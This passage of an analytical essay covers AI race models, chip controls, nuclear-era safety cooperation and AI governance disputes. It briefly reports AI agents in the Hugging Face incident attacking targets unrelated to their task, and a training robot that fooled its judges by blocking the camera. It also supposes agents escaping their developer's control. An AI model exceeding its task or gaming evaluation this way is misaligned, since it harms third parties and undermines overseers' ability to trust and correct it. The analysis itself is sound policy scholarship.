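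The study compares different places, so it cannot measure exactly how much total violence the aid caused. If some paramilitary groups moved closer to the bases, the national increase would be smaller than the local one. The study also tests the effect of aid, not of the Leahy laws, which did not exist for the first half of the period. But even perfect vetting of army units' past conduct would not have stopped a clean unit from later passing weapons to its paramilitary allies.

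#### Does the vetting work?

Colombia's peace tribunal found that soldiers killed at least 6,402 civilians between 2002 and 2008 and falsely presented them as guerrillas killed in combat, often because commanders rewarded high body counts. The Leahy laws were in force throughout these years, and Colombia was one of the largest recipients of American military aid. Vetting under these laws may have prevented some killings, since nobody knows how many there would have been without it, but it failed to prevent thousands of others.

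Carrying out the checks is part of the difficulty. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2016 that American officials had completed only some of the vetting that State Department policy required for Egyptian forces. Equipment is harder to vet than training, because a government may receive a large shipment of ammunition and decide later which units will use it.

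The helper's own interests can also affect the result. Charles Blaha, who used to run the State Department office responsible for vetting, argued in 2024 that a special procedure for Israeli forces had made it much harder to find a unit ineligible and had never led to such a finding. The State Department denied applying a double standard. Whoever is right, officials judging a close ally may be reluctant to reach a conclusion that would damage the alliance. Private advisers can have the same problem with a client who provides most of their income.

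Help with decisions may be even harder to contain than weapons. An inspector can look for a missing rifle by its serial number, but a forecaster trained at a health ministry can move to the secret police without taking anything an inspector could find. Before training the forecaster, an adviser would need to know where the ministry's staff tend to work next and who else in the government can order forecasts from them.

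## What models of a technology race say about better-informed states

Suppose an adviser manages to find and help two governments with decent goals, and the help stays with the ministries that received it. Each government now judges its own research and its rival's more accurately. If the two are in a technology race, where rivals can gain speed by spending less on safety, a disaster may still become more likely. Several mathematical models show how this could happen, though they differ on the conditions under which it would.

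### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, which could be companies or countries, competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a fixed maximum, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

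Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. Enmity is the loss a team feels when a rival wins and the rival's AI works. A team with an enmity of 0.3 values that outcome at 0.7, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader would like to be careful, but the more careful it is, the easier it is to overtake. Write *s* for the leader's safety, *L* for its lead in capability and *E* for enmity. To win, the laggard has to choose a safety level just below *s* − *L*, so winning is worth almost *s* − *L* to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the laggard values that success at 1 − *E*. The laggard will therefore overtake whenever

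*s* − *L* > *s* × (1 − *E*), which is the same as *s* > *L* ÷ *E*

So the highest safety level the leader can choose is *L* ÷ *E*, capped at 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety of 0.2 and an 80 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.4 gives a safety of 0.8 and a 20 per cent chance. When the lead is 0.1, the laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1, which would be worth just under 0.1 to it. Staying behind is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so it has no reason to make that cut. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top two teams in a race of any size.

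An adviser can raise the risk of disaster by making one government more capable. Suppose the lead is 0.4 and the adviser helps the laggard run its laboratories better, which raises its capability by 0.3. The lead shrinks to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 80 per cent, even if the laggard is the nicer government. The same help for the leader would let it be completely safe. If both gain 0.3, the lead and the risk stay the same.

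#### The value of ignorance

Armstrong and colleagues also consider the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Two teams then each have an even chance of winning. If a team cuts safety by a small amount *c*, its chance of winning rises by *c* divided by the maximum capability *M*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *E*. But the cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by *c* ÷ 2, because half the time it would have won anyway and now has a less safe AI. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *M* ÷ (2*E*), again capped at 1.

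If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones. In a two-team race, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x* ÷ (1 + *E*), where *E* is enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.6.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

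| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Once a team knows its own capability, also learning its rival's can raise or lower the risk of disaster. In the first row, a spy or forecaster who reveals the rival's capability lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent, but in the last row the same information makes disaster about seven times as likely. When capabilities vary widely, a team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and it then wins only if its rival is weak too, which is rare. Two teams that know each other's capabilities cut their precautions whenever they are close in capability, which happens more often than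 both being weak.

No adviser can make a decision-maker completely ignorant. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to complete ignorance, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true of a company that has already built several generations of AI systems.

The risk also depends on the number of teams. With no information, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, two teams are perfectly safe, but five teams each choose a safety of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

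### Races that depend partly on luck

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, but real researchers can be lucky. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) therefore adds a measure of how decisive a small lead is. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is 52 per cent when decisiveness is 1, 62 per cent when it is 5 and 99 per cent when it is 50. As decisiveness increases without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

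Luck makes cutting corners on safety less worthwhile, because doing so improves a state's chance of winning only slightly. Luck also changes the effect of information. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, knowing both states' capabilities was safer than knowing only one's own when decisiveness was below about 6, where luck matters more, and more dangerous above that. When a race depends a lot on luck, close rivals have little reason to abandon their precautions, so the main effect of knowing both states' capabilities is that weak states learn they are too far behind for cutting corners to help much.

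Intelligence about a rival may therefore be fairly safe early in a race, when nobody knows which approach will work, and dangerous near the end. But better reasoning about the technology can bring that later stage closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments had much better estimates. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race had become more decisive, and American spending on the bomb reached 0.4 per cent of national income by 1944. The first test went ahead although some of the physicists still had some fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

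In the race to build the atomic bomb, accurate forecasts of the physics probably increased the danger, but an accurate forecast of Germany's progress might have reduced it. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

#### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show how secrecy can make a race worse. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The Americans hurried to catch up. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, compared with their own 40.

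By 1965, however, the United States had more than 1,000. Most of that growth came after the Americans had learned how far ahead they were, whereas in the model a state that discovers a large lead can relax. The missing information may explain how the race began, but not why it continued after the Americans corrected their mistake.

In the space race, by contrast, the Soviet Union revealed how advanced it was by launching Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite less than four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that openness was dangerous where rivals were close and useful where they were far apart. Their fourth case, the many countries that accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, also fits this pattern. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations,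 though, and none of them measures how much safety a state gave up.

The loser may also cause a disaster, for example in a test it runs before the race is over. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this makes both states less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states' precautions matter equally, each chooses a safety level 45 per cent lower than it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. The exception is when complete safety was already easily worthwhile.

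### When better safety knowledge raises the risk

So far the states have learned about capability. They could instead learn how to prevent accidents, but Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe doubt in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that this would be safer, because people who can do something more safely may do it more often or choose a more dangerous version of it. This is known as risk compensation.

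For example, a government might have two versions of a new weapon. The weak version carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster and is worth 3 if nothing goes wrong. The strong version carries a 30 per cent risk and is worth 10. A disaster is worth −40 to the government. The weak version's expected value is 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 40 = 2.14, and the strong one's is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the government uses the weak one. Researchers then find a way to cut the strong version's risk to 10 per cent. Its expected value is now 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so the government switches, and the risk of disaster rises from 2 to 10 per cent.

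If the researchers had cut the risk to 1 per cent, the switch would have made everyone safer. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that safety improvements always reduce the total risk once a technology is safe enough. That threshold is lower when enmity is high. If the government hated its rival so much that the strong version was worth 30, it would have used that version even at a 30 per cent risk, and the same research would have cut the risk to 10 per cent. Bitter rivals are more dangerous overall, but they may benefit more from a modest safety improvement because they would have taken the risk anyway.

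In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call the middle range a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to use but not for everyone else. Suppose a disaster would also cause a loss of 200 to other countries. When the government in the example switches weapons, it gains about 3, while the expected loss to the others rises from 4 to 20. The government has made no mistake, so teaching it to reason better would not help. Guest and colleagues suggest regulators should be able to block such systems, but they still think research on making AI do what its developers intend is very valuable overall.

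Stafford and colleagues also qualify the idea that a larger lead is safer. The laggard usually waits if enmity is moderate or if it is very weak, and the risk then rises if it catches up. But a capable laggard that badly wants to win may use a dangerous version of the technology because it has no other way to get ahead. The risk then falls if it catches up, so helping it could be safer. An adviser would have to know how capable and how hostile the laggard is, and could easily misjudge either.

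### When rivals can slow down

The earlier models don't allow one rival to respond when another holds back. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh included such responses in two 2026 papers. Both papers are about companies, although Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China.

*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that improve a technology until each decides to stop for good. Progress at the frontier may cause a disaster that ends both companies' profits, and the danger ends only if both stop. If the danger is great enough, each would like to stop as long as the other does. When each can see immediately what the other is doing, both stop, because a company that stops knows that its rival will notice and follow. When companies learn of each other's decisions only after a long delay, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues. In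 one numerical example, both companies may keep going until disaster strikes if learning that a rival has stopped takes more than 15 periods on average.

Faster news can make things worse if the companies distrust each other. With the same numbers, suppose each thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is the kind of company that would ever stop. If news takes three periods on average to arrive, two reasonable companies can still tacitly agree to stop at the same time. If it takes one period, each would rather continue until it has proof that the other has stopped, and the race always ends in disaster. If it takes half a period, stopping first is worthwhile because a reasonable rival will follow so quickly. A government that improves its intelligence service from poor to fairly good could therefore do harm that an excellent service would avoid.

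In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the companies can slow down, pause and start again while safety research advances at its own pace. Disaster is possible only when the leading company is ahead of the safety research. The outcome depends on how dangerous that lead is, measured as a rate of disasters per period. In a version where safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, two companies that start level cannot sustain restraint if the rate is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. Above 1, it no longer makes sense to race against a rival that always races, because even a short slowdown gains a company more than it loses.

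Fudenberg and Koh assume that the companies know how great the danger is, but their result suggests what might happen if the companies were wrong. If the danger is really 1.2 and both companies think it is 0.4, they will race, and an honest forecast could give them a selfish reason to slow down. If it is really 0.4 and they think it is 0.7, an honest forecast could end their restraint. Correcting beliefs about the danger therefore helps only if rivals tend to underestimate it. The forecast also has to come early enough, because a leader already far ahead of the safety research may prefer to keep racing rather than wait for it to catch up.

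In this model, faster safety research makes restraint easier, because a company that keeps pace with the research gives up less growth. This result is more encouraging than risk compensation. If the research moves at 80 per cent of the companies' top speed instead of half, and the danger is the same however far the leader gets ahead, the two thresholds fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. *Safety Not Guaranteed* seems to reach a different result because it covers safety research that makes a tempting weapon less dangerous, whereas here the research allows rivals to move faster without taking any risk.

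Secrecy makes restraint even harder. If a company works at full speed for six months while pretending to work at half speed, it has a three-month lead by the time its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can gain by letting an outside evaluator report on their unreleased systems. These reports also reveal a rival's position, and in some of the earlier models that information increased the danger. It is more useful here because a rival that learns of cheating can respond by speeding up, which gives each company a reason not to cheat.

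### Learning how large the danger is

These models deal mostly with what a state knows about its rival's position, and much less with governments that are wrong about the danger. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that chooses a safety level of 0.8 knows that its AI has exactly a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Real developers make mistakes about this risk. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that researchers were training to grasp objects. It put its hand between the camera and the object, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. A government might decide to wait if outside tests caught such errors, even if it learned nothing about its rival.

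Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to this when they vary how bad a disaster would be for each state. As the average harm from a disaster rises, the race becomes safer, or no more dangerous. They use this result to compare democracies with autocracies, which they expect to care less about casualties. But a ruler who doesn't realise that an accident would destroy his own capital will behave much like one who doesn't care. Correcting that mistake should make both him and his rival more careful, since in the model a careless opponent makes even a careful state take more risk.

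Knowing the danger may not be enough to prevent a race when there are many competitors and a large prize. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the industry is split among more companies, they shift resources from safety to speed. Once the market is large enough, the companies race even though they expect that reaching artificial general intelligence will leave them worse off. Because they already expect this, an adviser who explained it would tell them nothing new.

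### Enmity, factions and deals

Most of these models also treat the rivals' goals as fixed. But enmity depends partly on what a government expects its rival to do after winning, and that expectation can be wrong. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.9 because each side expects the winner to dominate the loser. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* then chooses a safety level of about 0.22. If both sides learn that the winner would share most of the benefits, enmity might fall to 0.4, and safety would rise to 0.5. Better information could also reveal that a rival would treat the loser worse than expected, which would raise enmity and lower safety.

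These models treat a state as a single person with one set of beliefs, but the US government of the 1950s had no single set of beliefs. The Air Force stood to receive many of the new missiles, so it had an obvious reason to believe that the Soviet force was large. A president with better ways of checking such estimates might have bought fewer missiles. This ordinary improvement in an institution's decisions could make a race safer by removing an exaggeration that no single rational player would have believed. A real race may also have more than two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the race to build artificial general intelligence, assumes two identical rivals but acknowledges that companies and smaller states may also take part.

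The models also mostly leave out agreements, although finding one may be the best use of better reasoning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has two countries choose separately between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence, and argues that self-interest could lead them to the moratorium. *The IAEA Solution* instead models a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The two can sometimes keep this bargain without anyone to enforce it, which is what states had difficulty doing in Fearon's account of war.

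Both sides could gain a lot from a deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader can expect only 0.2 from the race and the laggard 0.1. If both agreed to be completely safe, the leader would still win, but it would get 1 and the laggard 0.5. Each would be five times better off with the same goals. The laggard would then be tempted to cheat, because it could win by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.9, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.9. As with Fearon's governments, inspections would help only if the leader could still respond to the findings.

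## Which states to help, and with what, in the race for advanced AI

In the race models, the same help can make a disaster more or less likely, depending on who gets it and when. The models' results conflict, but governments and AI companies already have to decide which countries may buy the best chips, what to tell a rival about an accident, and what an army may do with an AI system it has bought.

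### A coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only for a while. The coalition would improve its AI quickly, protect its supply of chips and keep chips away from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior, and would also offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually, even its opponents would do better to accept the offer than to compete.

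The proposal rests on how much power Amodei expects AI to give a state. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) describes a hypothetical data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, 10 million of whom might plan military strategy and another 10 million design weapons. A country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A small lead could also become impossible to close, because each generation of AI can help to build the next.

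If one government may come to dominate the others, its goals matter a great deal. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because it combines strong AI companies with autocratic rule and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies are his second-greatest worry, ahead of both AI companies, including his own, and other non-democratic countries with large data centres. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. Chae's findings on armies in civil wars give some support to this preference for democracies.

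A lead is also supposed to improve safety. Amodei would deny chips to autocracies for a few years to give democracies time to build AI more carefully. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped China from evading chip controls and copying American models. With an 18-month lead, they could spend 12 months on extra testing and still finish six months ahead.

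But a company can't use its country's whole lead for testing if a domestic competitor is close behind. If the two best American companies are two months apart, the one in front can't spend 12 months on testing without falling ten months behind the other, even if the United States is far ahead of China. Amodei therefore wants common rules for companies in democratic countries.

Members of the coalition would have to reject AI-powered repression and limit their own governments' use of AI. Less naturally aligned countries could join if they met the same standards. The proposal is therefore partly a way to change countries' goals, since membership would reward them for governing better. In this respect it is more demanding than MacAskill's suggestion of giving responsible people more power. The strongest member might not meet the standards itself, and it isn't clear who would expel it if it didn't.

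### A race that nobody wins

In *The Hopium Wars*, MIT physicist Max Tegmark replied to the 2024 proposal. He argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls the result a suicide race. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but here both sides lose enormously if either one builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), because people are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it.

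Amodei agrees that people could lose control of AI, so the two differ mostly on how likely this is and what a rival's victory would be like. Suppose the coalition has a 70 per cent chance of finishing first if it races hard, and a 50 per cent chance if it proceeds carefully. It values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 0.2 and a loss of control at 0. If the winner has a 10 per cent chance of losing control at the careful pace, then that pace is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.54.

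If racing raises the chance of losing control to 20 per cent, the race is worth 0.8 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.608, and the coalition should race. If racing raises it to 40 per cent, the race is worth only 0.456. If a rival's success were valued at 0.5 instead of 0.2, racing would be barely better than the careful pace even with the 20 per cent risk.

A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought this was the crux, and guessed that Amodei considers permanent authoritarian rule much more likely than a loss of control. A government could misjudge either probability. An adviser who helped it estimate both more accurately might change its policy without changing its goals.

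Tegmark proposes building "tool AI" instead, AI that people can control and that helps with specific tasks. Each country would set safety standards in its own interest, as it already does for drugs and aircraft, and would block AGI until a developer could show with numbers that it was safe. The United States and China could begin without a treaty. Once both had standards, they would have a reason to harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

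This would work well for dangers that a government expects its own citizens to face. It would work less well if the government expected AGI to give it a decisive military advantage, since it might then exempt its own laboratories. Tegmark answers that nobody can gain an advantage from a system that nobody controls, but whether this persuades a government again depends on its estimate of the risk of losing control.

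#### Amodei's call to slow down

In January 2026 Amodei still thought it untenable to stop AI development or even slow it much, because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he wanted to slow it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task.

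Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify everyone's compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in this order.

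In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster and argued that the risk depends on how people build and govern it. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, now that researchers have AI systems worth studying. He does not want the United States to give up its lead, but the essay is much closer to Tegmark's view than Amodei's earlier essays were, since it presents China as a possible partner as well as an opponent.

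#### Who is outside the coalition?

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) objects that dangers such as an engineered virus would cross the coalition's borders. Inspectors have to go where the danger is, and a country is more likely to follow rules it helped to write. Ryan points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections included rivals as well as friends, whereas Amodei's June essay presents developing countries mainly as recipients of benefits.

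Ryan admits that inspection can be very hard to agree on. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons, ending about a decade of negotiation. He concludes that governments should start designing inspections early. But the same history could support starting with a smaller group whose members already trust each other.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a better AI model would lead to military dominance when factories, energy and alliances matter too, and how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. A critique in *Current Affairs* argues that Amodei is handing terrible power to an American government that had just invaded another country. An adviser could share Amodei's fear of autocracy and still think that the United States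 can't be trusted with that power.

### Chips and selection by denial

An adviser who helps only good institutions can refuse to help the others, but the US government can also stop other people from helping them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the machines that make them the most important controllable factor in whether China catches up. Chips suit this kind of policy because few companies can make the best ones and a government can count the chips.

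The United States has restricted shipments of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent access to chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this gap. BIS (2026), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, says the rule brings controls on remote access closer to those on shipping the chips themselves.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia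 H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Operators can't avoid it by dividing the work between linked data centres. Those that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule requires licences based on where the buyer is. A Chinese company that looks for tumours in X-rays needs a licence on the same terms as one that looks for dissidents in crowds, although an official could treat them differently when deciding whether to grant it. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. The government is worried that chips sent there will end up in China. Brazil and Indonesia hold competitive elections, so the restricted countries are not all autocracies.

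Denying Chinese companies access to chips seems likely to slow them without stopping them. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all remote access to Nvidia chips. Such a delay would give American companies more time to be careful, if they used it for that.

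The main objection is that denial may also make a rival more hostile. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, doubling a lead makes the leader no safer if enmity doubles too. China may also work harder on its own chips, though Amodei thinks it would do that anyway. A company that has to ration its computing power might cut safety tests before it cuts the work that brings in customers.

### What nuclear rivals told each other

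Keeping chips from a rival does nothing to prevent an accident with the chips it already has. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Each wanted to stay stronger than the other, but neither wanted the other to start a war by mistake.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador later recalled giving his telegrams to a messenger who came by bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, the Soviet government announced the decision on the radio, partly to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which began working that August.

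The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, because leaders thought written messages were less likely to cause misunderstandings than telephone calls. Each side wrote in its own language. Both sides encrypted their messages with machines that anyone could buy from a Norwegian manufacturer, so neither had to reveal its own secret methods.

In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. When American aircraft took off towards the ship, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders where the aircraft were going and why, so that the Soviets would not mistake the flight for an American attack on Egypt. The message helped a hostile government judge a shared danger more accurately without giving it a new weapon.

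#### Locks on warheads

Around 1960, some American nuclear weapons in Europe had little to protect them from theft or unauthorised use. Engineers designed a coded lock, called a permissive action link, that stops anyone without the code from arming the weapon. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered the armed forces to fit such locks to nuclear weapons in Europe.

The United States also wanted Soviet weapons to be hard to misuse, since a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war as easily as a rogue American officer. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks publicly at a conference on arms control. The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, though it is hard to know how much American openness contributed.

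The general idea of a warhead lock was easy to share because it revealed very little about how to build a bomb. The detailed engineering is harder to share because a good lock sits deep inside the warhead. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million on this but had decided not to share the locks themselves, partly because lawyers thought sharing them would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistani officials feared that American equipment might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

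Suspicion of spying can also end this sort of help. In the mid-1990s, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began technical exchanges on subjects such as guarding nuclear material. The exchanges collapsed at the end of the decade, around the time a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

So helping a rival is easiest to justify when the help is a simple safety idea that the rival can build and check for itself. Even such ideas have drawbacks. Locks on nuclear weapons may have made governments more comfortable keeping the weapons close to a border, where a crisis could put them at risk. Locks also protect a dictator from his own generals, though most people in neighbouring countries would probably accept that in return for fewer loose warheads.

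### Safety work that rivals could share

Ben Bucknall and co-authors looked for similar opportunities in a 2025 paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They assess each research area by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give one side a chance to harm the other. They conclude that ways of verifying what others are doing with AI and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

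A protocol might set out whom to call when an AI system escapes its developer's control, and which computers to disconnect first. Two rivals could write it together without either learning how the other trains its models. It could be similarly safe to jointly develop a way of measuring how much computing power a data centre has used. Neither side would trust a meter the other built alone, so they have a practical reason to work together.

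A test for dangerous abilities is less suitable to share with a rival. To find out whether an AI system can help someone make a more infectious virus, the testers need to know which steps are difficult and what a correct answer looks like. A rival that received the complete test would learn much of this. The testers could share the method and keep the questions secret, but then the rival would have to trust their results.

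The objection to all such cooperation is that visits and joint projects give spies an opportunity, and that some safety research makes AI more useful. For example, a technique that stops a model from ignoring instructions also makes it more useful to a military. Bucknall and co-authors claim that the risk varies a lot between areas, not that any area is free of it.

#### The American and Chinese incident channel

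In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The case for the channel is much like the case for the hotline. Suppose a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident escaped from an American company and damaged a hospital's computers in Chengdu. Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack. If American officials called early, they could explain what had happened and help Chinese engineers stop the agents.

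But an attacker would also call it an accident. As Fearon argued about July 1914, a message may change very little if the sender gives up and risks nothing by sending it. To be believed, the American company might have to hand over records of what its agents did, which could reveal how capable its unreleased models are.

There are few public results so far. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Voice of America, the American treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this. The nuclear powers took about ten months after the missile crisis to get a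 hotline working, so a slow start doesn't mean the channel will fail.

### Evidence that could speed up other developers

Governments need to know how quickly AI is improving, but the best evidence on this can also help other developers improve their own AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates this difficulty. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

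METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This explanation is plausible, because a table showing which research tasks an AI system had made much faster would help a regulator judge the danger and also help a competitor decide what to try next.

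METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It also described the important redactions in general terms. These disclosures make it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing result by claiming it is secret. But they don't let anyone else check METR's reasoning, and METR said that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

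A Chinese official who reads the assessment has to trust an American evaluator's account of an American company's data. The official may suspect that the company is exaggerating its progress to frighten rivals, or playing it down to avoid regulation. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could help the companies they work in and the governments that trust them. A rival government would probably believe the results only if it had helped choose the evaluators, and companies would be much more reluctant to let those evaluators in.

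As a compromise, the two governments could agree on a question, such as whether an AI system can now do a month of research without human help, and have a jointly chosen team answer yes or no without sharing the evidence. The answer would still reveal something about who is ahead, which can be dangerous when the rivals are close, but it would reveal much less than the full data. A warning that both governments believed might be worth that risk.

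### The bad principal problem

So far the help has gone to states as developers of AI, but states are also its customers. Much work on AI safety tries to make an AI system do what its principal, the person or organisation it works for, wants. If that work succeeds completely, the system will also carry out harmful orders. This "bad principal problem" is an instance of Vaintrob's formula, because obedience raises the quality of whatever the principal is doing, good or bad.

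Soldiers' disobedience has sometimes protected people. A general who orders soldiers to fire on a peaceful crowd needs most of them to obey, and if a third refuse, the order may fail. An army of drones that always obeys removes this protection. Amodei argues that autocracies today are limited by their need for people to carry out orders, and worries that a democratic government could also use such drones to seize power with only a few "fingers on the button".

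One remedy is to build AI systems that refuse some orders. But if the manufacturer chooses which ones, a private company has a veto over an elected government. Amodei suggests that autonomous weapons should answer to courts and legislatures as well as to commanders, perhaps through a legal panel that can switch them off. He would also ban their use inside the United States. These rules would leave the choice with public institutions, but a government that already ignores its courts might ignore the panel too.

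### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a company can set conditions on how a state uses its products. Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, and the terms ruled out using Anthropic's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a deadline to agree.

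Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation normally meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

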